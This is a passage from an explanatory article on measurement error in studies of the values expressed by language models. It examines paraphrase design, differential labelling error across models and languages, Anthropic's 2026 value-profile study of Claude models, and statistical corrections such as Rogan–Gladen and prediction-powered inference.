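A changed answer is not always an error, because a small change in the prompt can justify it. If the son in Pourdavood's scenario were 13 instead of 19, he would depend far more on his parents, and good advice might pay more attention to his safety at home.

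Pourdavood also added to each scenario a sentence naming the country the user was writing from. Claude adjusted its tone but hardly changed its position on the survey's scale, which Pourdavood interprets as a failure to adapt to other cultures. But the scale can miss appropriate changes. For example, if the parent lives in Egypt, where the authorities prosecute gay men, Claude could add a warning about legal danger while supporting the son just as strongly.

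The gap in GYROval between how models act and how they judge others' actions may also be partly justified. A model might approve of an employee who defies an unfair rule but still hesitate to break one on a user's behalf without asking.

Changing the writing task altered Llama 3.3 70B's country rankings in 22 of Trhlik's 60 tests, much more often than paraphrasing did. A school essay and a lively video script can reasonably differ on which country has the best vibes. But across all five models, changing the task also altered 31% of the rankings for democracy and life expectancy, where the facts are the same in any format.

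### Choosing paraphrases that keep the facts

To test wording alone, a researcher has to hold constant every fact that could reasonably affect the decision. It helps to list these facts before writing any paraphrases: who is affected, how serious and likely any harm is, what people have agreed to, which options are available, and whether the model is advising or acting. The paraphrases can then vary in grammar, sentence order and neutral synonyms.

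The table applies this to a shortened version of the accountant's message, "I have four months of savings. Should I quit?"

| Rewording | Suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "My savings would last four months. Should I leave my job?" | Yes | The facts and the question are the same |
| "I have only four months of savings. Should I quit?" | Doubtful | "Only" suggests that the user thinks this is too little |
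| "I have some savings. Should I quit?" | No | It omits how long the savings would last |
| "I have four months of savings. Do I have a right to quit?" | No | It asks about permission, not about what is wise |

People who have not seen the model's answers should then check whether each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because researchers who discard paraphrases for changing the answer guarantee a steady result. Moore and colleagues reviewed 657 English questions on controversial topics and removed three paraphrases that subtly changed the meaning. One pair asked whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and whether doing so is its "responsibility". A person could favour such a path without thinking that the government has a duty to provide it.

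Moore's team also asked annotators whether all the paraphrases of a question were "asking the same thing". Asking whether a reasonable person could answer two paraphrases differently would be a stricter check and would catch the citizenship example more reliably.

The researcher should compare both the profiles and the number of individual decisions that change with those from repeat runs of the original prompt. It also helps to include a version that changes a relevant fact, such as four years of savings instead of four months. If the advice stays the same, its steadiness across paraphrases may only mean that it doesn't depend on the user's circumstances.

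## When a difference between models or languages is real

Suppose a labelling model finds honesty in 42% of one model's responses and 48% of another's. The second model may be more honest, or the labeller may make more mistakes on its text. How far an observed share can stray from the true one depends on two properties of the labeller. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of responses expressing a value that the labeller marks. The false positive rate is the share of responses not expressing the value that the labeller marks anyway. For any group of responses:

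observed share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

If 40% of responses express honesty and the labeller has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, it correctly marks 36% of all responses and wrongly marks another 6%, so the profile shows 42%.

### What labelling errors do to a gap

The table applies the formula to three invented comparisons between two groups of responses, which could come from two models or two languages. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.

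| False positive rates | True shares | Observed shares | True gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 40% and 50% | 42% and 50% | 10 points | 8 points |
| 10% and 20% | 40% and 40% | 42% and 48% | none | 6 points |
| 10% and 20% | 50% and 45% | 50% and 51.5% | 5 points | 1.5 points the other way |

In the first comparison, the labeller makes errors at the same rates in both groups, and the observed gap is smaller than the true one. When error rates are equal, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is 0.8 here. Equal error rates can't create a gap where none exists, and they can't reverse one unless the labeller does worse than guessing. A researcher who knew the rates were equal could therefore trust the direction of an observed gap and treat its size as an underestimate.

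The other two comparisons show differential error because the second group has a higher false positive rate. This creates a gap between equal groups in one comparison and reverses a real gap in the last row.

Differences in false positive rates distort comparisons most when a value is rare. Suppose a value is present in 2% of responses in each of two languages, and the labeller detects about 90% of those cases in both. False positive rates of 1% and 2% then give observed shares of 2.8% and 3.8%, so the value appears about a third more common in the second language. For common values, differences in sensitivity matter more, as in the earlier example where the labeller missed honesty more often in the tactful model than in the blunt one.

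A labeller can be equally accurate in two groups and still produce a false difference between them, so testing its accuracy in each group is not enough. Suppose a labeller has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in English, and 96% and 14% in Hindi. If 40% of responses in each language express the value, it labels 90% of responses correctly in both. But it finds the value in 42% of English responses and 46.8% of Hindi responses, because a larger share of its mistakes in Hindi are false positives.

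### Three models and twenty languages

Anthropic's July 2026 study makes both kinds of comparison. Its 309,815 conversations came, as The Decoder reports, from two weeks in May 2026, and all of them involved subjective tasks. The researchers grouped the 3,307 value names from the 2025 study by hand to make the checklist of 339 values, and built the four axes from values that tend to occur together:

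- Deference (accommodation, respect for preferences) against caution (responsible guidance, harm reduction)
- Warmth (positive framing, encouragement) against rigor (accuracy, transparency)
- Depth (nuance, critical thinking) against brevity (compliance, accommodation)
- Candor (intellectual honesty, humility) against execution (results orientation, optimisation)

The four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments for task, topic and users' values. If all 339 labels varied equally, four randomly chosen directions would capture about 1.2%, so the axes summarise a real pattern in the labels. The other 85% includes random labelling errors and variation in values that is independent of the axes.

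On some axes, the two values can appear together. According to The Decoder, a conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution, although more warmth tended to come with less rigor. A shift toward depth therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has become less brief.

Each model's position is its average distance from the mean of all conversations, in standard deviations:

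| Model | Deference or caution | Warmth or rigor | Depth or brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 deference | 0.17 warmth | 0.14 brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 deference | 0.10 rigor | 0.08 brevity |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 caution | about 0.07 rigor | 0.23 depth |

Opus 4.7's rigor figure is calculated from the other two models' figures. Because the models had equal samples, their positions on each axis should sum to zero, and on the other two axes they do, within rounding. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans toward candor and Opus 4.6 toward execution.

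The largest gap in the table, 0.38 standard deviations, is between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Which model wrote a response explains only about 3% of the variation along that axis.

Languages differed most on warmth versus rigor and candor versus execution. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. It leaned furthest toward candor in Dutch and toward execution in Indonesian. It showed the most deference in Arabic, where it also leaned toward brevity, and the most caution in English, where it leaned toward depth.

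Those last results are not fully independent, because accommodation and respect for preferences are among the strongest contributors to both deference and brevity. If the labeller marks these two values too readily in Arabic, the scores for Arabic will shift on both axes.

### Sampling error and systematic error

Each combination of a model and a language has about 5,160 conversations. The standard error of an average, its typical distance from the true average due to chance, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. For one model in one language, that is 1/√5,160, or about 0.014 standard deviations, and for the difference between two such averages it is about 0.020. A model's average over all twenty languages covers about 103,000 conversations, so its standard error is about 0.003.

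These figures assume that the conversations are independent, which they are not if the same people appear repeatedly. If every user contributed ten conversations, and any two conversations with the same user had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would nearly double from 0.014 to 0.027. Even then, chance could not explain a model's position of 0.24. Random labelling mistakes do not change this conclusion, because the measured spread already includes them.

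However, a larger sample does not reduce the labeller's bias. If the labeller rates Hindi responses as 0.05 standard deviations warmer than they are, the false gap is 2.5 standard errors with 5,160 conversations per group, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A sample large enough to detect Anthropic's small differences will also pick up small biases, and a significance test does not distinguish between the two.

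Small biases can also add up across labels. Suppose ten warmth labels carry equal weight on an axis, each is present in 20% of conversations, and any two of them correlate at 0.1. If the labeller's false positive rate for each label is 2.5 points higher in Hindi, the share of conversations given each label rises by two points, or 0.05 standard deviations. The total of the ten labels rises by 0.11 standard deviations, because the biases all push in one direction while the ordinary variation in the labels partly cancels out. A shared bias is plausible for warmth because one polite phrase could lead the labeller to mark warmth, positivity and encouragement together.

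The same calculation can estimate how biased the labeller would have to be to explain a difference between models. Opus 4.7 is 0.33 standard deviations more cautious than Opus 4.6. For labelling error to explain the whole gap, the labeller would have to raise the rate of each of ten caution labels by almost six percentage points more for Opus 4.7 than for Opus 4.6. The labeller was Sonnet 4.6, so favouritism toward its own writing is not an obvious cause. A difference in length might contribute, because a response that explains more gives the labeller more text in which to find a value, rightly or wrongly. But six points on every label is a lot, so the caution gap is probably at least partly real.

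Sonnet 4.6's own warmth is less certain, because some models judge their own writing differently from other models' writing. To explain its position of 0.17, this bias would have to be about three points on each of ten warmth labels.

It is harder to tell whether a difference between languages is real than whether a difference between models is. The three models' responses come from the same developer and cover the same languages, but the same labeller may interpret each of the twenty languages differently. With 339 values, there are 6,780 combinations of value and language, each with its own sensitivity and false positive rate.

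### Adjusting for what users express

The adjustment for users' values matters because, according to Anthropic's account of its 2025 study, Claude is disproportionately likely to mirror values that users express, such as "authenticity". But the same process labelled both users' values and Claude's, and errors in the labels for users' values can leave some of the original bias in place.

In an invented example, Claude behaves identically in Hindi and Russian, expressing warmth in 60% of conversations with warm users and 20% of conversations with other users. Half of the Hindi-speaking users are warm, compared with 30% of the Russian-speaking users, so Claude expresses warmth in 40% of Hindi conversations and 32% of Russian ones. A perfect adjustment for user warmth would compare warm users only with warm users and other users only with other users, which would remove the eight-point gap.

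Now suppose the labeller finds 80% of the warm users and wrongly marks 10% of the others as warm, in both languages. The group labelled "not warm" then contains some warm users, and more of them in Hindi because more Hindi users are warm. Among users with the same label, Claude still looks about four points warmer in Hindi. Adjusting for the label has removed only half of the gap, although the gap was entirely due to the users.

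The adjustment can also create a false gap. Suppose 30% of users are warm in both languages, so Claude's warmth is 32% in each and the unadjusted comparison correctly shows no gap. The labeller correctly marks 90% of warm users as warm in both languages, but it also wrongly marks 20% of the other users as warm in Hindi and only 5% in Russian. Many users labelled "warm" in Hindi are therefore not warm. Claude is less warm with those users, so among users labelled "warm" it appears about nine points less warm in Hindi than in Russian. Averaged over the users labelled "warm" and the users labelled "not warm", the false gap is about three points.

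In both examples, the labels for Claude's own values are perfect. In practice, the labeller may make related mistakes on both sides of a conversation. If it reads too much warmth into polite Hindi, it will overstate the warmth of both users and Claude, and the adjustment will cancel some of the error in Claude's labels. How much it cancels depends on how the two errors are related, which nobody can tell from the labels alone.

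Even if every label were correct, adjusting for users' warmth can remove part of the difference that the study set out to measure. A user who receives a friendly first answer may write a friendlier second message, so some of the warmth attributed to users may be a result of Claude's warmth. Labelling only the user's first message would avoid this problem but would miss values that users express later for reasons of their own.

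Anthropic illustrates its findings with two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. The data are consistent with this example but contain no such pairs. Anthropic compared different people's requests after adjusting for category, and two business plans in the same category may deserve quite different feedback.

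### Do labelling models read every language alike?

Most of the direct evidence concerns judges' verdicts on answer quality rather than value labels, but it does show whether a model applies one standard across languages.

The cleanest design uses parallel texts, which have the same content in every language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used them for tasks including question answering, mathematics, summarisation and dialogue. LLM judges evaluated each dataset's reference answers, so that the material would match exactly. They either answered yes or no or gave a grade from 1 to 5.

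This tests the judge's sensitivity, as used in the formula. Every answer is meant to be right, so the share of yes verdicts in a language shows how often the judge recognises a right answer. It can't show how often the judge would accept a wrong answer, which matters more for rare values.

The design also makes kappa hard to interpret, because kappa can be low when nearly every verdict is yes, even if two languages have identical totals. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports an average kappa of about 0.3 across languages for one study. Many verdicts on single items evidently change with the language, but the figure needs similar caution because a low kappa alone doesn't show that one language gets systematically higher scores.

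The same review describes a comparison of chatbots in which models and people chose the better of two responses. Agreement between them averaged a kappa of 0.49 and was significantly lower for Bengali and Odia. If value labels follow the same pattern, languages with less training data will have noisier labels. This noise usually shrinks the measured differences between models within a language, but it can also raise that language's average if more of the mistakes are a wrong yes than a wrong no.

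The wording of the labelling prompt can matter as much as which languages are involved. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared nine ways of prompting four judges in 27 languages and collected 1.07 million scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Writing the prompt in the language of the text instead of in English raised some judges' scores and lowered others' on the same content. The average over all the judges hid this.

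This result means that translating the labelling prompt for each language is not neutral, even though it may look fairer. Translating the prompt could make Hindi responses look warmer with one labeller and less warm with another. Using an English prompt for all languages keeps the instruction fixed, but the labeller may still match English value names more easily to English text.

The effect can also affect comparisons between models. The paper cites Chung and Freienthal (2026), who found that a judge's ranking of systems changed across three related European languages. They attribute this to how the judge represents each language internally.

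Asking the labeller repeatedly does little to help. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), voting among several of a labeller's answers in one language gave about the same results as a single answer, as one would expect if the errors were systematic. Voting across languages was unstable and did substantially worse than a single answer on two of the tests. The paper's method, which is designed to give the same verdict on matching texts in different languages, improved both accuracy and consistency.

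### Manual review

Anthropic checked its labels in three ways, including manual review, but neither the main text of its article nor The Decoder's account of the study gives an error rate for any value or language. The 98.8% approval rate from Huang and colleagues can't be used instead, because it applies to an older Claude model that named values freely.

Ruling out differential error would take a large review. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false positive rates of 10% in one language and 20% in another, at the usual 5% significance threshold, reviewers would need about 200 responses per language that don't express the value. To detect the difference between 5% and 7.5%, which shifted the ten warmth labels by 0.11, they would need almost 1,500 per language. These figures are for one value and two languages, and the reviewers would have to read both languages well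 enough to recognise ordinary politeness.

A smaller review can still find gross errors, such as a value the labeller has completely misunderstood. It would also be more informative if it concentrated on the few values that contribute most to each axis, because most of the 339 contribute less than average.

### The translation test

The second check used 800 conversations translated into eight languages. This tests language bias much better than a general review does, because the content stays roughly the same. If the labeller marks more warmth in the Hindi version of a conversation than in the English one, the extra warmth can't come from a difference in what users asked for.

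The precision of such a test depends on how many conversations it includes in each language. If the positions of an original and its translation correlate at 0.8, the average shift has a standard error of 0.022 standard deviations with 800 pairs per language, and 0.063 with 100. A test with 800 pairs could therefore detect a bias of 0.05, but one with 100 could easily miss a bias of 0.1, which is as large as some of the differences between models.

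Translation can also change the values in a text. Hindi has three common words for "you", ranging from intimate to respectful, so a translator working from English has to choose a level of courtesy that the original does not specify. A respectful form might make the response seem warmer to both a Hindi reader and the labeller. If so, an extra label for warmth is correct for the translation but is not evidence of how the labeller handles the original.

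Conversely, a translation may lack the features that mislead the labeller. When Claude writes in Arabic from the start, it might use conventional blessings or compliments that an English response would not contain. A labeller that mistakes these for personal warmth would show no bias on conversations translated from English, because the translations would not include them. Finding no bias on translated text therefore does not fully rule out bias on text that Claude wrote in the language itself.

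Translating in both directions helps. The invented figures below are average positions toward warmth, with negative numbers toward rigor.

| Original response | Labelled in Hindi | Labelled in English |
|---|---|---|
| Written in Hindi | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Written in English | −0.02 | −0.10 |

An ordinary study would compare the Hindi responses labelled in Hindi with the English responses labelled in English and report a gap of 0.30. When the labeller reads both sets in the same language, whether Hindi or English, the gap is 0.22. The other 0.08 comes from the labeller's reading of Hindi or from the translation. Even the 0.22 doesn't measure only Claude's behaviour, because the Hindi and English conversations began with different requests and one set in each comparison is a translation.

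The test covered eight languages, while the study compared twenty. A labeller that treats Hindi and English the same way may still treat Indonesian differently. The Decoder reports that Anthropic does not rule out remaining language bias, which is the right conclusion from such a check even if its results were good.

### Staff and user impressions

Anthropic also compared the profiles with how people describe the models. Users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff associate it with transparency and humility, and the company's launch post called Sonnet 4.6 "warm, honest, and prosocial". Anthropic takes the match as a sign that the method picks up real differences between the models.

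The impressions are some evidence that the differences are real, though much weaker evidence than a blind test would give. A labeller working at random would probably not have placed Opus 4.7 furthest toward caution, and users could complain about hedging without knowing about the study. But staff may know what character a model's training was meant to produce, and The Decoder points out that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. People and the labeller may also react to the same surface features. If exclamation marks and emoji make a response seem warm to both, they will agree whether or not the advice shows any care for the user.

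It is also easy to find matches after seeing the results. The launch post called Sonnet 4.6 honest as well as warm, but honesty is one of the main values at the candor end of the fourth axis, and Opus 4.7 is the model that leans that way. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as known for rigor and as leaning furthest toward it, yet the published positions imply that Opus 4.6 leans slightly further. The description may refer to particular values on which the models diverge rather than overall position, but then the axis does not quite match the model's reputation. Asking staff and users to rank the models on each axis before they saw any results would have been a fairer test.

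The study's descriptions of behaviour could also help check the differences between models. Whenever the tool labelled a value, it also wrote a short account of how Claude had expressed it, and the accounts for Opus 4.7 often mention unprompted warnings about risks. People could count these warnings without deciding whether they express "responsible guidance" or "harm reduction". A higher count for Opus 4.7 would support the finding that it is more cautious, without relying on how the labeller applies value names.

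The impressions concern the models' general character, so they don't support the differences between languages. Tests without a labeller provide more relevant evidence. In Won and colleagues' study, for example, models made different choices when the dilemmas were in English instead of Korean. Anthropic's evaluations have also found differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests. Claude's advice is therefore unlikely to be identical in all twenty languages, but the size of each measured difference is doubtful, as is its direction when the gap between two languages is small.

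## How to reduce label error and correct for it

A researcher who labels responses with a model must choose the model and word the labelling prompt, and these choices can decide the conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in group A than in group B", once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels. A comparison of two models' value profiles has the same form.

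For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These figures describe what a researcher could find by searching through the combinations, and any search this wide turns up false results. If 90 combinations each had the conventional 5% false positive rate and erred independently, at least one would give a false result 99% of the time. The real combinations weren't independent, because they labelled the same texts. When the search was limited to the seven best models, the 94.4% fell to 69.7%.

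The error rates under ordinary use are more worrying, because they occur without anyone searching through combinations. A combination picked at random produced a false positive 26 to 33% of the time, depending on the model, instead of the intended 5%. Baumann and colleagues also averaged the false positive rate with the rate of missed or reversed differences. By this average, the best models led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time and the smallest models 50%.

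Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. "No difference" means only that the difference in the human labels was not statistically significant, so a machine result just past the threshold counts as an error even if the two estimates are close. The false positive rate approached 70% for such borderline hypotheses, but false positives were also common far from the threshold. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably label more accurately, but accurate labels only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time, which can happen when the few mistakes fall mostly in one group.

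Baumann's team also tested 21 combinations of remedies. Choosing the labelling model by its performance on a human-labelled sample lowered the overall error rate by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Replacing some machine labels with human ones, without any further correction, left false positives at 30 to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels cut false positives to about 10%. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used machine labels. A low false positive rate is not enough on its own, since random labels had a rate of only 8% but missed 93% of the real differences.

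### Fixing the choices in advance

Pre-registration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing any results. For value labels, the plan would name the labelling models and their versions, the labelling prompts, the value list, the treatment of unusable answers and the main comparison. This prevents a researcher from trying many combinations and reporting the most interesting one, but it doesn't make the chosen combination accurate. A researcher who picked one of Baumann's combinations at random and pre-registered it would still have had a false positive rate of around 30%.

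Registering several combinations of labelling model and prompt, and reporting all of them, is more informative. With three labelling models and three prompts, a researcher gets nine estimates of the same gap between two models. If eight estimates put one model 4 to 7 points ahead on honesty and the ninth puts it a point behind, readers can see that the direction of the gap is fairly stable but its size varies. The registered plan should also state what would count as a finding, for example that the average gap is significant and at least eight estimates have the same sign.

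A labelling model can change between versions even if the plan names it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A developer that upgraded its labeller between two value profiles could mistake a difference like this for a change in the model being profiled. Regrading 20 stored essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

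### Repeats and votes

Running the labeller several times and taking the majority label reduces random error. If each call is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five calls is right 84% of the time. But if a polite phrase causes the labeller to wrongly label a response as warm in 70% of calls, the majority of five calls is wrong 84% of the time on such responses. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the accuracy of a vote depends on whether the calls lean toward the correct answer.

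In Sunkavalli's study, differences between repeated calls accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in grades, compared with 16.7% for differences in the models' overall strictness and 14.3% for their differing reactions to particular essays. On average, the strictest model graded 189 points below the human reference and the most lenient 30 points above it. More calls would have measured these offsets more precisely without reducing them. The models' correlations with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56, did not reveal the offsets.

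Repeated verdicts can also make a labeller look more consistent than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of the repeats first collected were exact copies, because the software that passed requests to the models was returning stored answers. A researcher who didn't check for this would conclude that the labeller never contradicts itself.

A vote among different labelling models can remove errors that only one of them makes. It works less well for errors that most of them make, such as reading concern for everyone as kindness to people close by, which the models tended to do with Chetvergov's Russian texts.

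### Which replicate is worth buying

A researcher with a fixed budget can buy more responses, more labellers, more wordings of the labelling prompt or more repeats. A crossed design shows which of these helps most. In a small pilot, every labeller labels every response with every wording, at least twice. A statistical model then splits each label into parts:

label = overall average + response + labeller + wording + interactions + repeat noise

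The interactions cover cases such as a labeller that is unusually strict about one kind of response. A study with one labeller and one prompt can't make this split. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that the labeller's errors in such a study merge with real differences between responses, and no later calculation can separate them.

In a comparison of two models, a labeller's general strictness cancels out, and what remains is how much the measured gap changes from one labeller to another. Leaving out the smaller interactions, the error in the gap is roughly:

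error variance = a/n + b/L + c/W + d/(n × L × W × R)

Here n is the number of responses per model, L the number of labellers, W the number of wordings and R the number of repeats. The letters a to d stand for how much the gap varies with responses, labellers, wordings and repeats.

Suppose the pilot shows that with 1,000 responses per model, one labeller, one wording and one repeat, the four terms would be 4, 9, 2.25 and 0.8 squared percentage points. They add up to 16.05, so the standard error of the gap is 4.0 points. Each change in the table doubles the number of labels.

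| Change | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 4.01 points |
| A second repeat | 3.96 points |
| A second wording | 3.81 points |
| Twice as many responses | 3.69 points |
| A second labeller | 3.34 points |

A second labeller is the most useful addition, and a second repeat hardly helps. With one labeller, even an unlimited number of responses would only bring the standard error down to 3.35 points, because b/L does not depend on n. These numbers are invented, and a pilot with two or three labellers would estimate b only roughly, but real data show a similar pattern.

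In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge and its interactions accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while wording alone and repeats each contributed less than 0.5%. He projects that using three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the original design. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would reduce the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

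Messing's percentages describe an average score, so they include general strictness, which largely cancels out in a comparison. Pan's experiment with "emphasis" and "prioritises" also showed that wording can matter more for values than it did for safety. A pilot on the actual task is therefore a better guide than percentages from other studies.

Anand studied comparisons between models directly, using 42 combinations of model and system prompt and nine judges that scored answers from 0 to 5. On one benchmark, a single judge needed 153 questions to rank the models as reliably as two judges did with 30. On the other three, a single judge could not match two judges with any number of questions. One of the nine judges was deliberately weak, which makes a second judge look more valuable. With six current judges, a single judge was more reliable, but adding questions still could not raise its reliability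 past a ceiling.

The format of the task made a larger difference. When the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring them one at a time, they agreed so closely about the models' relative quality that one judge was enough. Pan and colleagues similarly found that averages stayed stable across different labelling models. Anand also found that an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so each pair needs to be judged in both orders.

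### Correcting a share for known error rates

More labellers and wordings do not remove a bias that they share. To correct for that, a researcher needs human labels. If people label some of the same responses as the labelling model, the researcher can estimate its sensitivity and its specificity, the share of responses without the value that it correctly leaves unmarked. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, then works backwards from the observed share:

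true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, a labeller with 90% sensitivity reported 42% and 48% honesty for two equally honest models because its specificity was 90% for the first model and 80% for the second. The corrected shares are both 40%, since (0.42 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.40 and (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.40.

If the researcher had measured the error rates on the first model only and used them for both, the second model's corrected share would have been (0.48 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 47.5%. The false gap between the models would have grown from 6 points to 7.5, because applying the same correction to both divides the gap by 0.80. The researcher therefore has to measure error rates separately for each model or language in the comparison.

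*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in real data. On biology questions with an answer key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge model's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

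That interval was so wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity for Gemma added up to only 1.09. When the sum is close to 1, the labeller marks a value almost as often when it is absent as when it is present, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. For example, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the formula corrects an observed share of 54% to 40% and one of 56% to 60%. At a sum of exactly 1, the labels contain no information about the true share.

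False positives distort estimates most when a value is rare, so the correction then also needs a precise estimate of specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A result of 91 out of 94 is compatible with a true specificity of about 91% to 99%. If the model marked 5% of a large set of pairs as similar, the true share could be anything from zero to about 4.5%.

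With even fewer human labels, the correction can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. The formula also can't recover missed cases when the labeller never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects, and the corrected estimate was still zero or below.

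Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show when the correction is better than using the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for a value present in half of all responses. By the same formula, they must exceed about 96% for a value present in 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human preferences met the condition, though a small model did on an easier set.

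### Correcting with a random human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the responses, and the researcher measures how far the machine labels are off on average:

corrected share = machine share in all responses + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

A labelling model might mark honesty in 48% of 10,000 responses. If it marks honesty in 47% of a random sample of 400 and people mark it in 39% of the same sample, the model overcounts by 8 percentage points, so the corrected share is 48 − 8 = 40%. This corrects the total but not the individual labels. In Sunkavalli's essay data, subtracting each model's average error, measured on 100 human-graded essays, only reduced the typical error on a single essay from 191 points to 160.

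*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples this estimate is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen one. It can still be less precise than using the human labels alone. With a sensitivity and specificity of 70% and a true share of 40%, its standard error is about 11% larger. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the machine labels a weight, which falls toward zero when they predict the human labels poorly. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5.

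The human-labelled sample has to be a random draw from the responses it corrects. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the value is more common in the human-labelled set than in the rest, even when the labeller's error rates are the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid then. A sample of English conversations therefore can't give the average error for Hindi ones, and each model and language needs its own sample.

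Design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami and colleagues that Baumann's team tested, applies the same idea to regressions, so a researcher can compare languages while adjusting for topic. It also helps with rare values, because people can label some kinds of response more often than others, as long as the researcher knows each response's probability of being chosen for labelling.

Suppose the labeller marks "dominance" in 200 of 10,000 responses. People read all 200 and a random 400 of the other 9,800, mixed together so that they can't tell which ones the labeller marked. They confirm 120 of the marked responses and find dominance in two of the unmarked ones. Each unmarked response in the sample represents 24.5 of the 9,800, so the estimate is 120 + 2 × 24.5 = 169 responses, or 1.7%. If people had found one missed case instead of two, the estimate would have been 1.4%, and if they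 had found three, it would have been 1.9%.

### How many human labels are enough

The number of human labels limits the precision of all these methods, however many machine labels there are. The table shows the 95% margin of error for the difference in how often two models express a value, when both express it in 40% of responses. The labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the last column uses PPI++.

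| Human labels per model | Human labels only | With 10,000 machine labels per model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±9.9 points |
| 400 | ±6.8 points | ±5.0 points |
| 1,600 | ±3.4 points | ±2.6 points |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many human labels. With 400 human labels, even unlimited machine labels would only reduce the margin from ±5.0 to ±4.9 points. Some of the differences Anthropic reported between Claude models are close to 0.1 standard deviations, which is about 5 points for a value this common. Checking a gap of that size for one value in each of twenty languages would therefore take at least 8,000 human labels per model.

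This limit explains why, in Baumann's results, design-based supervised learning and a related method missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture of human and machine labels, although they reduced false positives. The uncorrected method got much of its ability to detect differences by treating thousands of biased labels as accurate. A corrected estimate has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty about that bias.

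### When people disagree about the right label

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure, and Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which annotators disagreed, which left an average agreement (alpha) of 0.91. People who label values usually agree much less than that. If the reference labels are disputed, a correction may only replace the machine's judgement with that of whoever labelled the sample.

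One reply is to define the target more narrowly, for example as the share of responses that trained readers would mark as honest under a published definition. The correction is then valid for that target even if other people would define honesty differently, but it doesn't show that the definition is good.

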